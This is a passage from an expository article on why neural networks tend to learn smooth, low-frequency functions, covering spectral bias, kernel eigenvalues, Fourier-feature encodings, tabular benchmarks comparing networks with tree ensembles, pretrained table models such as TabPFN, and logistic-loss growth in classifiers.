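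*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) considers strings of +1s and −1s whose label is the product of the first two entries. One network memorises the training set with one neuron per string, each active only on that string, while another computes the rule. The two can have the same curvature summed over all directions, in which case this measure of flatness can't separate them. Weight decay still favours the network that computes the rule, because its weights are smaller. Transformers that compute the parity of long strings, by contrast, have steep minima.

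### Slopes measured in image networks

The theorems above all concern networks with one hidden layer. For the deep networks used in practice, the evidence for smoother functions comes mainly from measurement. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, measured geometric complexity, which is the average squared slope of the network's function at the data points:

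GC = (1/n)·Σ |∇f(xᵢ)|²

The slope is with respect to the inputs. For a classifier, f stands for the outputs before they are converted into probabilities, and the squared slopes of all outputs are summed.

If the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, a ramp of width h contains a fraction h/2 of them. The squared slope at each of these inputs is 1/h², so the geometric complexity is 1/(2h), which is 5 for a width of 0.1 and 50 for a width of 0.01. But if the ramp fits between two neighboring data points, the geometric complexity is zero. A low value therefore shows that the function is gentle at the training points, but it may still jump between them.

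Dherin and colleagues expected large steps to reduce this quantity because gradient descent with learning rate η approximately follows a continuous descent on the loss plus (η/4)·|∇L|², where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The extra term favours paths on which the loss changes gently with the weights. In a neuron a·ReLU(wx), the output changes at a rate of a·x with w and a·w with x, so a smaller a reduces both. They proved a related inequality for deep networks, but under it, lower sensitivity to the weights leads to lower sensitivity to the inputs only if certain factors, which depend on each layer's weights, do not shrink too fast. The extra term also vanishes wherever the gradient is zero, so it can influence the route to a minimum but does not make any minimum unstable. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*,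 used the same link between first-layer weights and inputs to show that the flatness of a minimum itself limits the slope of the function.

The main experiments trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using SGD without momentum. Higher learning rates lowered geometric complexity and raised accuracy on unseen images, although every network reached zero training loss. Smaller batches had the same two effects. Geometric complexity also fell with stronger weight decay, with a penalty on the largest stretching factor of each layer, with a penalty on the gradient of the loss, and with a larger share of wrong labels. The results were similar with momentum and with Adam. Dherin and colleagues plot these effects without stating percentages, so it is easier to tell their direction than their size.

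They also penalised geometric complexity directly, on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, and accuracy on unseen images rose. This is better evidence that gentle slopes help than the correlation alone. The experiments with learning rates show that larger steps led to gentler slopes at the data, but not whether the cause was the extra gradient term or the limit of 2/η.

An earlier paper from the same group, *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (2021), found the effect of the learning rate on the same network and images. *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2024) measured geometric complexity at the layer that represents each image just before classification. It used VGG-13, another image network, on CIFAR-10, with learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, batches of 8 to 256 images and several strengths of weight decay. It reports that geometric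 complexity controls neural collapse, in which the representations of all images in a class shrink towards a single point. The representation then varies little within each class but keeps the classes apart, so a network can change slowly around its data points and still separate discrete categories.

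## A sum of waves: slow variation is learned first

The slopes measured in image networks describe functions after training. To study the order in which a network learns the parts of a function, researchers use Fourier analysis, which expresses almost any function on an interval as a sum of sine waves, each with its own amplitude (height) and frequency (cycles per unit of input). Networks usually fit the low frequencies first, a tendency known as spectral bias. According to *Spectral methods* (2026), two groups first observed it at about the same time, and one called it the F-Principle.

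### Ten waves

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 neurons on a sum of ten sine waves. The waves had frequencies of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, and each had an amplitude of 1. The training data were 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. They trained the network for 80,000 steps with Adam, using all 200 points at every step so that sampling noise could not affect the result. Every 100 steps, they measured how much of each wave its output contained.

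On average over ten runs with different random phases, the network learned the waves in order from slowest to fastest. The order was the same when the amplitudes increased with frequency, from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, even though the fastest wave then contributed a hundred times as much to the squared error as the slowest.

Rahaman and colleagues explain this partly by the size of the weights. They prove that for a ReLU network with one input, the component at frequency k is at most of order N·L/k², where N is the number of straight pieces and L is the steepest slope. If the number of pieces is fixed, strong fast waves require steep slopes and so large weights, which develop only gradually during training. The norms of the layers' weights did grow as the network fitted the faster waves. But this is only an upper bound, and the growth could be a result of fitting fast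 waves rather than the cause of the delay. Networks whose weights barely move also learn slow waves before fast ones.

To test how robust the waves were, they trained a network on the frequencies from 10 to 50, moved its weights by varying distances in 100 random directions, and measured the waves again. On average, the fast waves faded sooner than the slow ones as the distance grew. So the weights that produce a fast wave have to match one another more precisely, and settings that produce strong fast waves make up a smaller share of all possible settings. This concerns how weights translate into functions, whatever the training method. It doesn't by itself explain why slow waves are learned first, because gradient descent doesn't pick weights at random.

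### Each error pattern has its own speed

The order is easiest to derive in the lazy regime. Near its starting weights θ₀, a network is approximately linear in the weights:

f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + J·(θ − θ₀)

J contains the derivative of every training output with respect to every weight. Let r be the list of errors at the training points, and let the loss be half the sum of their squares. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by −ηJᵀr, which changes the errors by J times that amount:

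r → r − ηKr, where K = JJᵀ

K is called the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for two training points measures how much correcting the output at one of them also moves the output at the other. There are certain error patterns, the eigenvectors of K, that K only multiplies by a number λ, the eigenvalue. The part of the error that follows such a pattern shrinks by the factor 1 − ηλ at every step. After t steps, the fraction left is

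(1 − ηλ)^t ≈ exp(−ηλt)

A pattern with a tenth of the eigenvalue therefore takes ten times as many steps. A higher learning rate speeds up learning only up to the stability limit, which here is 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue.

Spectral bias follows if slow waves have large eigenvalues and fast waves small ones. Macià and Nakamura (2026) proved this in *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* for a network with one input and one hidden layer. The kinks in this network stay at evenly spaced points, and only the output weights and a linear term change. They also studied the limit of infinitely many neurons, where the output weights form a function ψ. Each ReLU contributes a kink in proportion to its output weight, so f″ = ψ.

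If ψ is a wave of frequency k and height 1, integrating it twice gives an f of height 1/(2πk)². Computing the gradient reverses this calculation, so when the error has frequency k, its effect on ψ is also multiplied by 1/(2πk)². The two factors make the eigenvalue proportional to 1/k⁴. The ends of the interval distort the waves slightly, but Macià and Nakamura show that the fourth power still holds for high frequencies.

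A wave with ten times the frequency therefore takes ten thousand times as many steps to learn, and after n steps the network has learned frequencies up to about n^(1/4). Macià and Nakamura found the same exponent for another activation function, e^(−|x|), which also has a corner at zero.

The eigenvalues fall more slowly with frequency if the biases change too. Shifting a neuron's kink slightly adds a small step to the output instead of a small ramp, and integrating once instead of twice divides a wave's height by 2πk only once. The eigenvalues then fall as 1/k², so a wave with ten times the frequency takes a hundred times as many steps to learn. Both calculations assume that K stays constant. Rahaman and colleagues trained all six layers of their network and used Adam, so the theory accounts for the order in which the network learned the frequencies but not for how long each took.

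### Why the edges of a square wave come last

A square wave, which jumps back and forth between −1 and 1, is the sum

(4/π)·(sin(2πx) + sin(2π·3x)/3 + sin(2π·5x)/5 + …)

The amplitudes of the waves that make up a square wave fall only as 1/k, so a lot of the function lies in fast waves. A triangle wave has corners but no jumps, and its amplitudes fall as 1/k². Once a network has learned the first wave, 19% of the squared error remains for the square wave and 1.4% for the triangle wave.

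If a network has learned all the waves up to frequency K and none above it, each edge of the square wave is a ramp with a slope of 4(K + 1) at its centre. The ramp rises by 2, so its width is about 1/(2(K + 1)) of a period. The last two columns of the table give the number of steps as a multiple of the number needed to learn the first wave.

| Highest frequency learned | Squared error left | Width of an edge, in periods | Steps, eigenvalues falling as 1/k⁴ | Steps, eigenvalues falling as 1/k² |
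|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.125 | 81 | 9 |
| 5 | 6.7% | 0.083 | 625 | 25 |
| 9 | 4.0% | 0.05 | 6,561 | 81 |
| 99 | 0.4% | 0.005 | 96 million | 9,801 |

The first wave already puts the two levels roughly in the right places. The later waves mostly sharpen the edges, and each takes longer to learn and reduces the loss less than the one before. Going from frequency 9 to 99 makes the edges ten times as steep, but under the fourth-power law it takes about 15,000 times as many steps and removes less than 4% of the original error. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that high-frequency errors often persist after the loss has practically levelled off, as one would expect here.

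Training actually fits all the waves partially at once, so there is no sharp cutoff, but the slope of an edge still grows as the fourth root of the number of steps, or as the square root under the milder law. The calculation includes no penalty on weights, so this delay is in addition to the large weights that a steep ramp requires.

### Gradient descent or the architecture?

In the derivation, the network and the data determine each wave's eigenvalue, and gradient descent makes that eigenvalue the wave's learning speed. A different optimiser can therefore remove the order in which the waves are learned. In *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026) studied methods that rescale each step using curvature information. In the lazy regime, the Levenberg–Marquardt method replaces the speed λ with λ/(μ + λ), where μ is a setting of the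 method. Suppose two waves have eigenvalues of 1 and 0.0001, a tenfold difference in frequency under the fourth-power law. Gradient descent learns the lower-frequency wave ten thousand times as fast as the other, but with μ = 0.0001 the speeds are about 1 and 0.5. As μ approaches zero, the method becomes Gauss–Newton, which learns every wave at the same speed except those with eigenvalues too small to invert reliably.

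Jiang and colleagues confirmed this with a network of 80 hidden neurons and a target made of three waves. With Gauss–Newton, the errors at the ten lowest frequencies fell at nearly the same rate until the network left the lazy regime, when this advantage ended.

Gauss–Newton removes the order of learning but not necessarily the preference for smooth functions. In the linearised model, gradient descent and Gauss–Newton reach the same function if they start from the same weights and fit the data exactly, because both find the fit that changes the weights least. The kernel therefore still determines the function's values between the data points.

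Changing the loss can reverse the order. Feng and colleagues trained the same network from the same starting weights on a target with waves at three frequencies in the ratio 1 : 6 : 36. With the ordinary squared error, the network learned the fastest wave last. With a physics-informed loss, which compared second derivatives, it learned that wave first, and the error in the slowest wave was still large after 3,000 epochs. Taking two derivatives multiplies an error of frequency k by a factor proportional to k², so the squared error is multiplied by a factor proportional to k⁴. This can offset eigenvalues that fall as the fourth power of frequency.

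The order in which a network learns frequencies also depends on its inputs. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that networks first learn the main directions of variation in the data, and that these are low frequencies for the usual inputs. In its example, the network receives waves of the input with random frequencies instead of the input itself. When these frequencies are centred on a value other than zero, the network learns frequencies near that value before the low ones.

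In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) looked for the preference in untrained networks. They drew weights at random, evaluated each network on a grid of inputs, and calculated the function's average frequency, weighted by amplitude. ReLU networks had low average frequencies at every depth from one to six layers, even with weights ten times the usual size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, the average frequency rose steeply with depth and weight size.

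Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept the frequency low for all activation functions. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a fixed mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying signals inside the network raised the frequency, but the network's width had no effect on it. Measures based on polynomials and on compression gave similar results.

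Teney and colleagues show that larger weights in a ReLU network leave the mix of waves the same, but the slopes can still grow. This is because larger weights mostly scale the function, and multiplying a function by ten makes every slope ten times as steep without changing its average frequency.

*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* seems to contradict them, since it describes ReLU as weakening spectral bias because its kinks can represent functions that aren't smooth. The size of the weights probably explains the difference. With small weights, a tanh neuron is almost a straight line and contributes hardly any fast waves, whereas a ReLU neuron always has a kink. With large weights, the tanh neuron becomes a step, which contains more fast waves than a kink.

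Teney and colleagues also found that an untrained network's preference carries over after training. They trained networks to classify lists of whole numbers by the remainder of their sum after division by 10, 7 or 4. The smaller the divisor, the faster the label alternates. ReLU networks learned the rule only for 10. For 7 and 4, they could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new lists. Some networks with other activations learned all three rules when the multiplier in front of each activation was set correctly, and faster alternation needed a larger multiplier. Some activations failed with every multiplier, so matching the frequency is not enough to learn the rule.

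As a counterexample, they built a network from sine waves of fixed frequencies, with no bias toward any of them. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new data. Gradient descent alone therefore does not guarantee a bias toward slow waves.

### Waves that are there from the start

In *How You Start Matters for Generalization*, Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues (2022) emphasize the function a network starts from. They sampled a sine wave of frequency 0.5, the lowest frequency that fits the samples, at points one unit apart. A ReLU network with ordinary random weights learned this wave. They then trained another ReLU network on a wave of frequency 5 before training it on the same points. It added the slow wave but kept the fast one, so it fitted every point but oscillated rapidly between them.

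Training on these data could hardly have removed the fast wave, because a wave of frequency 5 has the same value at any two points one unit apart and so is constant across the training points. The result agrees with Jin and Montúfar's theoretical finding that, in the lazy regime, training penalises curvature only in the change from the starting function.

A network with Gaussian (bell-shaped) activations fitted the data smoothly when it started with small weights, and irregularly when its starting weights produced fast waves. Ramasinghe and colleagues also trained nine image classifiers on random labels before the correct ones. All nine still fitted the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, but their accuracy on new images fell, for example from 88% to 72% for VGG16 and from 87% to 49% for ConvMixer. This is weaker evidence about frequency, because training on random labels also changes the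 weights in other ways.

The theorem applies to any model with differentiable outputs, whatever its architecture. In any such model, the speed at which gradient descent changes a wave approaches zero as the wave's frequency goes to infinity. But the theorem gives no rate and doesn't rank any two particular frequencies, so it doesn't imply that a network learns frequency 5 before frequency 50.

Teney and colleagues dispute that the starting function is the cause. They took an architecture that favours simple functions and gave it initial weights that produced a complex one, but gradient descent did not end at a complex solution. They conclude that the architecture shapes the function both before and after training. The two results may be compatible, since a fast wave in the starting function should survive only where the training data do not contradict it and the weights change little.

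Teney and colleagues say their results don't refute explanations based on gradient descent. The experiments suggest that the architecture makes slow functions common among all weight settings and gives slow waves larger eigenvalues, so gradient descent learns those waves first. There is strong evidence that gradient descent is not the sole cause. But an untrained network has no order of learning, so random weights cannot explain why the edges of a square wave sharpen last.

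### Making fast waves look slow

One remedy is to change the inputs. Rahaman and colleagues placed their data on a flower-shaped curve in the plane and defined the target by position along the curve. The more petals the curve had, the faster the network learned waves with frequencies from 20 to 200. The curve swings in and out, so a function that varies quickly along it can vary more slowly across the plane. More petals also helped with classification, where the labels changed abruptly because they came from thresholding a sine wave. With 20 petals and a frequency of 200, two networks each classified nearly every training point correctly but disagreed widely away from the curve.

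To help a network learn high frequencies, Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, replace the input coordinate x with waves such as cos(2πbx) and sin(2πbx) for many frequencies b. A wave of frequency 50 is hard to build from x, but if that wave is already one of the inputs, the network only has to scale it. The added waves raise the kernel's eigenvalues for high frequencies. They also make the kernel depend only on the distance between two points, so the network treats all parts of an image alike.

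They trained networks to give the colour at each position in an image, using a quarter of the pixels for training and the rest for testing. Using 256 random frequencies as inputs reduced the mean squared error about fourfold for photographs and sixteenfold for images of text. They also trained networks to output 1 inside a three-dimensional shape and 0 outside, so the correct output jumps at the surface. Near the surface, the overlap between the predicted and real shapes, as a share of their combined volume, rose from 86% to 97%.

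The frequencies are hard to choose. If they are too low, the network still learns fine detail too slowly, and if they are too high, it fits the training points but produces false detail between them. In a test with 32 training points, giving more weight to high frequencies always lowered the training error, but the error on new points was lowest at an intermediate setting. The spread of the frequencies mattered much more than the shape of the distribution they were drawn from. Letting gradient descent adjust the frequencies along with the weights did not help, so Tancik and colleagues tuned the spread on separate data. Covering all frequencies evenly is impractical with many inputs, because the number of waves needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

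Feng and colleagues automate part of the choice. They train a network for a while, find the strongest frequencies in its output, and add matching waves to its inputs. For a target with frequencies 2, 20 and 40, this reduced the relative error after 10,000 epochs from 18.8% to 1.1%. The error jumped when they added the new waves, then fell. The method can select only frequencies that are present in the early output.

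### Sine neurons and learned curves

Another remedy replaces ReLU with a sine in every layer, as in SIREN, the network that *Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions* (2020) introduced. Its starting weights must be drawn uniformly between −√(6/n) and √(6/n), where n is the number of inputs to the layer (about ±0.15 for n = 256). This keeps the distribution of signals the same from layer to layer, so deep networks remain trainable. *Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) adds that a common factor on the weights can speed up their training without changing the signals at the start, and stresses that the sine works only with matching starting weights.

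Networks that learn fast waves easily can fit poorly between the data points. Ramasinghe and colleagues fitted networks of increasing depth to eight points from a sum of two slow waves. The ReLU networks stayed smooth, while the sine and Gaussian networks became more erratic with depth. So few points do little to rule out the fast waves that such networks learn easily. This matters much less for an image with a known value at every pixel.

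Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) learn a curve for each connection, often a spline on a grid, instead of a single weight. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which KANs learned fast waves within a few iterations, unlike ordinary networks. The eigenvalues of KANs fall more slowly with frequency, and a finer grid extends the range of frequencies they can represent. But the loss also curves more sharply, which can make training unstable, and a very fine grid makes the network more sensitive to noise. A slightly coarser grid can improve predictions on new data.

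Changing the loss or the optimiser avoids some of these problems but creates others. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) lists several methods that adjust spectral bias with losses based on Sobolev norms, which also penalise errors in the derivatives. The physics-informed loss in Feng and colleagues' experiment does something similar, but it fitted the slow wave badly, so they added a second, ordinary network for the slow part of the solution.

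Curvature-based optimisers must solve a large system of equations at every step, and the networks they train can also generalise worse. Jiang and colleagues trained one transformer with a form of Gauss–Newton and another with Adam on a modular arithmetic task. The first began to generalise earlier but stalled at 45% accuracy on new examples, while the second reached 100%. Switching from Gauss–Newton to Adam partway through training also brought accuracy to 100%. On handwritten digits, 2,000 steps of Levenberg–Marquardt followed by 20,000 of AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, likewise recovered the accuracy lost with Levenberg–Marquardt alone. Jiang and colleagues suggest that curvature-based methods explore the lazy regime quickly but tend to stay close to it, so the network needs an ordinary optimiser to move beyond it.

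## Tables of mixed data, where the target is often irregular

Researchers chose most of the target functions discussed so far, and could make them as wavy or abrupt as they liked. Tables of real data are a more natural test. Their columns mix different kinds of data, such as age, income, postcode and date, and the target often changes abruptly at some value in one column, such as a retirement age or an income limit.

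Decision trees are a common method for such data. Each split compares one column with a threshold, for example "age below 65", and every row in a final group gets the same prediction. A tree can therefore reproduce a jump of any height with one split, whereas the weight norm needed to represent a ReLU ramp grows without limit as the ramp narrows. A network represents gentle slopes more simply than a tree does. To follow a straight line from 0 to 1 with errors of at most 0.01, a tree needs 50 groups, but a network needs one neuron.

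In practice, people combine many trees. A random forest averages trees grown on random samples of the data. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the remaining errors. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used programs for gradient boosting.

### The 2022 benchmark

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared three tree methods with four kinds of network on 45 data sets, mostly with 10,000 training rows or fewer. The networks were a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain network of fully connected layers), a ResNet (an MLP with residual connections) and two transformers. They tried about 400 random settings of each method on each data set, and the trees did better no matter how many settings were tried. The gap was narrower on data with only numeric columns, but most of it remained.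 On the few data sets large enough to test with 50,000 training rows, the gap usually seemed to shrink.

The choice of data sets may have slightly favored the trees. Grinsztajn and colleagues left out data sets on which a linear model did almost as well as a default ResNet and default boosted trees. This removed tasks that were too easy, but also some of the smoothest targets.

### Smoothing the training targets

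To find out whether irregular targets caused the gap, they replaced each training label with a weighted average of the labels around it:

ỹᵢ = Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)·yⱼ / Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The weight K falls off with distance along a bell curve, and they varied the curve's width ℓ. They used only classification tasks with numeric columns and kept the five most important columns of each data set, because this kind of smoothing works poorly with many columns. They smoothed only the training labels.

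Even slight smoothing clearly lowered the trees' accuracy on test data, but it barely affected the networks. The trees had therefore used the fine detail in the labels to predict new rows correctly, so that detail was not just noise. The networks had apparently not learned it.

The experiment is better evidence about narrow patterns than about single thresholds. Suppose the label depends on one column and the rows are evenly spaced. Smoothing turns a jump from 0 to 1 into an S-shaped curve that still crosses 1/2 at the same place, so a model that predicts the likelier class loses no accuracy. But smoothing can erase a narrow stripe of 1s between 0s. If the stripe is as wide as ℓ, its smoothed value peaks at 0.38, and any stripe narrower than about 1.35ℓ stays below 1/2 and disappears from the predictions. The trees therefore probably lost accuracy on labels that switch back and forth over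 short distances, which fits the finding that networks learn fast waves last.

Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a default random forest and a default MLP on the two most important columns of a data set about electricity. The forest reached 85% accuracy on test data and the MLP 80%. The forest had learned irregular changes along the date column that the MLP missed. The researchers could find settings with which a network learned these changes, but only with difficulty.

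### Why the direction of the columns matters

They named two other causes, both concerning the columns rather than smoothness. The first is that tables contain many uninformative columns. Removing the less important half of the columns hardly changed the accuracy of boosted trees. Removing uninformative columns narrowed the gap between MLP-like networks and the other models, and adding columns of random numbers widened it.

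Second, an ordinary MLP treats all directions in the input space alike. If we rotate the data, so that every new column is a mixture of the old ones, training works just as well. The network therefore has to learn from the examples which directions matter. For any learning method that is unaffected by rotation, the number of examples needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns.

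When Grinsztajn and colleagues rotated their data sets at random, the networks went from losing to the trees to beating them. Rotation preserves distances and slopes, so the targets were as irregular as before, and irregularity alone cannot explain why trees do better on the original data. The abrupt changes also have to line up with individual columns, where a single split can capture them. A tree can only approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase, and even 25 steps across a square leave 1% of its area on the wrong side.

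### Encoding a number as bins or waves

Changing how a number enters the network can make steep functions easier to learn. Gorishniy, Rubachev and Babenko (2022), in *On Embeddings for Numerical Features in Tabular Deep Learning*, divided the range of each column into bins and replaced the number x with one value per bin. For a bin from b to b′, this value is

- 0 if x lies below the bin
- 1 if x lies above it
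- (x − b)/(b′ − b) if x lies inside it

For example, with bin edges at 0, 40, 65, 67 and 90, an age of 66 becomes (1, 1, 0.5, 0). Each value is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 across its bin. If a bin is 0.01 wide, the output of a single neuron with both weights equal to 1 can rise by 1 within it, at a representation cost of 1. Building the same ramp from the raw number with a one-hidden-layer network has a representation cost of 200.

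One version put roughly equal numbers of rows in each bin. Another fitted a small decision tree to each column and used its thresholds as bin edges, so the bins were narrow where the target changed quickly. A third encoding was a variant of Fourier features, with trainable frequencies and separate waves for each column.

They tested these encodings on eleven data sets, most of them chosen because boosted trees did well on them. The table compares ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. The ranks are averages over all eleven data sets, and lower numbers are better in both columns.

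| Ensemble | Average rank | Error on California house prices |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, raw numbers | 8.5 | 0.486 |
| MLP, small ReLU layer for each column | 5.5 | 0.463 |
| MLP, bins with equal numbers of rows | 5.1 | 0.433 |
| MLP, bins from a decision tree | 5.1 | 0.435 |
| MLP, waves | 3.0 | 0.453 |
| XGBoost | 4.6 | 0.434 |
| CatBoost | 3.6 | 0.430 |

The ranks vary so much between data sets that the difference between 3.0 and 3.6 means little, but the plain MLP clearly ranked worse. Gorishniy and colleagues also gave XGBoost the wave features, and it did not improve. We would expect this if the wave features solve a problem that only networks have.

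Sharper functions explain only part of the improvement. The small ReLU layer has no bins or waves, yet it accounts for more than half of the gain in rank. It processes each column separately, so the network is no longer invariant to rotations of the data. Grinsztajn and colleagues suggested that losing this invariance matters more than the type of encoding. Depth may also contribute, because an extra layer makes steep slopes easier to produce.

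Gorishniy and colleagues also tested an encoding that jumps from one bin to the next, replacing the ramp inside each bin with a constant. With bins from decision trees, this change made the results worse on six of eight data sets. The encoding discards a number's position within its bin.

### Learning the activation function

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made networks less smooth in a different way, by replacing ReLU with an activation function learned for each task. They described this function by its values at about 50 points between −5 and 5, joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the function held fixed, and an outer loop then adjusted the function to lower the error on held-out data. Each round used new starting weights and a new split of the data, so that the function would not depend on any one run. Finally,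 they fixed the function and trained a network with it from scratch.

For image classification, the learned activation functions brought almost no improvement over ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, a smoother function that many networks already use. When it started from a flat line, it ended at a wavelet, a short burst of waves, which worked equally well. So ReLU-like shapes aren't the only ones that suit this task.

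They then used the same images for regression. The network had to output the number of the class, from 0 to 9, and an answer counted as correct if the nearest class number was the right one. The learned functions now helped on all four data sets:

| Images | Accuracy with ReLU | Accuracy with learned function |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 73.9% | 75.1% |
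| House numbers (SVHN) | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.1% | 22.6% |

This is an unusual regression task because the classes are numbered arbitrarily. For the clothing images, class 4 has to lie between classes 3 and 5 although the garments have no such order, so the output has to rise and fall more than most real quantities would. The gains therefore show that ReLU is a poor choice for an irregular target, but not that it is a poor choice for regression in general.

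The learned activation functions were also quite specific to the image set they were learned on. A function learned on one set beat ReLU in only 4 of 12 cases when Teney and colleagues used it to train a network on another. The function learned on photographs lowered accuracy on handwritten digits from 76.7% to 57.6%.

The experiments on tables used 16 classification data sets from the benchmark by Grinsztajn and colleagues. MLPs with ReLU generally did worse than boosted trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. A much simpler method also closed it. This method used tanh(αx) as the activation function and chose α, which sets the steepness of every neuron, on held-out data. Because it left the input columns unchanged, it gives the most direct evidence that smoothness held the networks back. Learning a separate function for each input column gave the best results, which were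 sometimes better than those of the trees. These networks had sharp boundaries at right angles to the columns, much like those of trees, but their results are less direct evidence about smoothness because the method changes both the steepness and the treatment of the columns.

Teney and colleagues also measured the complexity of the trained networks. They followed the output along straight lines between training points, subtracted the linear trend between the two end values, and added up the remaining rises and falls. In image regression, more complex functions were more accurate, and the networks with learned activations were the most complex. In image classification, complexity and accuracy were not correlated. On some tabular data sets, simple functions were the most accurate and ReLU did well, while on others complex functions were the most accurate and learned activations brought larger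 gains.

This measure reflects how often the output changes direction more than how steeply it changes. A single climb from 0 to 1 scores 1.8 if it takes up a tenth of the line and 2.0 if it takes up a thousandth, but each further rise and fall of the same height adds about 2. So the correlation supports the same conclusion as the smoothing experiment, that ReLU networks miss changes that go back and forth, but it gives little evidence of how much difficulty a single steep step causes.

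The networks were small MLPs. Teney and colleagues tuned settings such as the learning rate only for ReLU, which if anything disadvantaged the learned functions. The same method largely removed grokking in arithmetic tasks.

### Networks that have already seen millions of tables

By 2025, trees had lost their lead. *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 models on 51 data sets selected from 1,053. Two networks trained in the ordinary way, TabM and RealMLP, did about as well as boosted trees or better, and so did pretrained networks on small data sets. *Position* (2026) notes that models reached their best performance only when several differently tuned versions were averaged. The gain from averaging cannot come from steeper functions, because an average of several networks is never steeper than the steepest of them.

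Pretrained networks have since moved further ahead. The best-known family is TabPFN. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced its second version, a transformer trained on about 100 million synthetic tables. The model takes all of a new table's training rows with their labels, together with the rows to predict, and outputs the predictions in a single pass without changing its weights. On data sets with up to 10,000 rows, its average classification score after tuning was 0.952, compared with 0.822 for tuned CatBoost, on a scale where 1 is the best result for each data set.

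TabPFN is pretrained on synthetic tables, and gradient descent never fits it to the table whose values it predicts. The bias of gradient descent toward smooth functions can therefore act only during pretraining. The synthetic tables determine which kinds of function TabPFN tends to predict. Hollmann and colleagues generated them with small neural networks, but also with decision trees and with rules that turn numbers into categories, so abrupt changes were common. In their test on a simple step function, TabPFN approximated the step well, while an MLP did badly.

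Even an ideal predictor of this kind would not output a true jump. Pretraining teaches the network to approximate an average over all the rules that could have produced the data, weighted by their probability. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between the last 0 and the first 1, this average is a straight ramp across the gap. The smallest-weight fit has the same ramp, so here the two approaches differ only in whether training reaches it.

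Later versions of TabPFN have dealt with irregular functions mainly through the pretraining data. According to Prior Labs' report on the third version, *TabPFN-3* (2026), an earlier version struggled with rapid oscillations, and better sine functions in the synthetic tables fixed this. TabPFN-3 beat tuned ensembles of each of the three main boosting programs on more than 80% of comparisons on TabArena. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes Mitra, another group's network, which was pretrained on a mixture of causal models and tree ensembles. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) cites an analysis in which the second version of TabPFN could represent faster variation when given more rows, an adaptation that a fixed preference for smooth functions would not produce.

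Input encodings have also returned. TabPFN-3.5, released in September 2026, passes each number through sines and cosines with 32 learned frequencies, which capture small differences better than the raw number does. It also receives each number's rank within its column. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that this version ranks first on TabArena, where every method in the top ten is now either a pretrained table model or a system that automatically tunes and combines many models. Prior Labs also doubled the width of the network and changed the synthetic data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the encodings.

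The newer networks thus performed better mainly because of pretraining and averaging, not because they are biased towards less smooth functions everywhere. Pretraining helped partly by making them more likely to predict jumps in some tables and smooth curves in others.

Networks without pretraining still lead on some data. On BeyondArena, a benchmark with larger and less uniform tables, tuned ensembles of MLPs did best on large tables and on tables whose test rows come from a later period than the training rows or from new groups, such as another hospital. Smoothness may be less of a handicap when the test rows are later, because an irregular pattern along the date column doesn't help with dates outside the training period. But many of the tables with later periods or new groups are also large, and among those with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best other models.

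## Classifiers: discrete labels, growing weights and steep directions

ReLU worked well in Teney and colleagues' networks when the networks classified images, but not when they had to output the class number as a single value. Classification is easier because no output has to jump. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. If the scores for two classes are x and −x, the chosen class switches abruptly at x = 0, although both scores are straight lines with gentle slopes.

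With two classes, a single score f is enough, and its sign gives the answer. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns the score into a probability, which is 10% at f = −2.2 and 90% at f = 2.2. If the score has slope s, the probability therefore rises from 10% to 90% over a distance of 4.39/s. A slope of 1,000 makes this distance a thousand times shorter than a slope of 1 does, but the answers are the same.

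### Why the scores keep growing

Training sharpens the scores anyway, because the usual loss for two classes keeps falling as scores on the correct side move further from zero. This is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yf)), where f is the score and the label y is 1 or −1. An example on the correct side has a loss of 0.31 if its score is 1 away from zero, 0.13 at 2 and 0.00005 at 10. Once every training example is classified correctly, larger weights still lower the loss, and no finite weights minimise it. Squared error, by contrast, is lowest when the outputs equal their targets, and its gradient is zero there.

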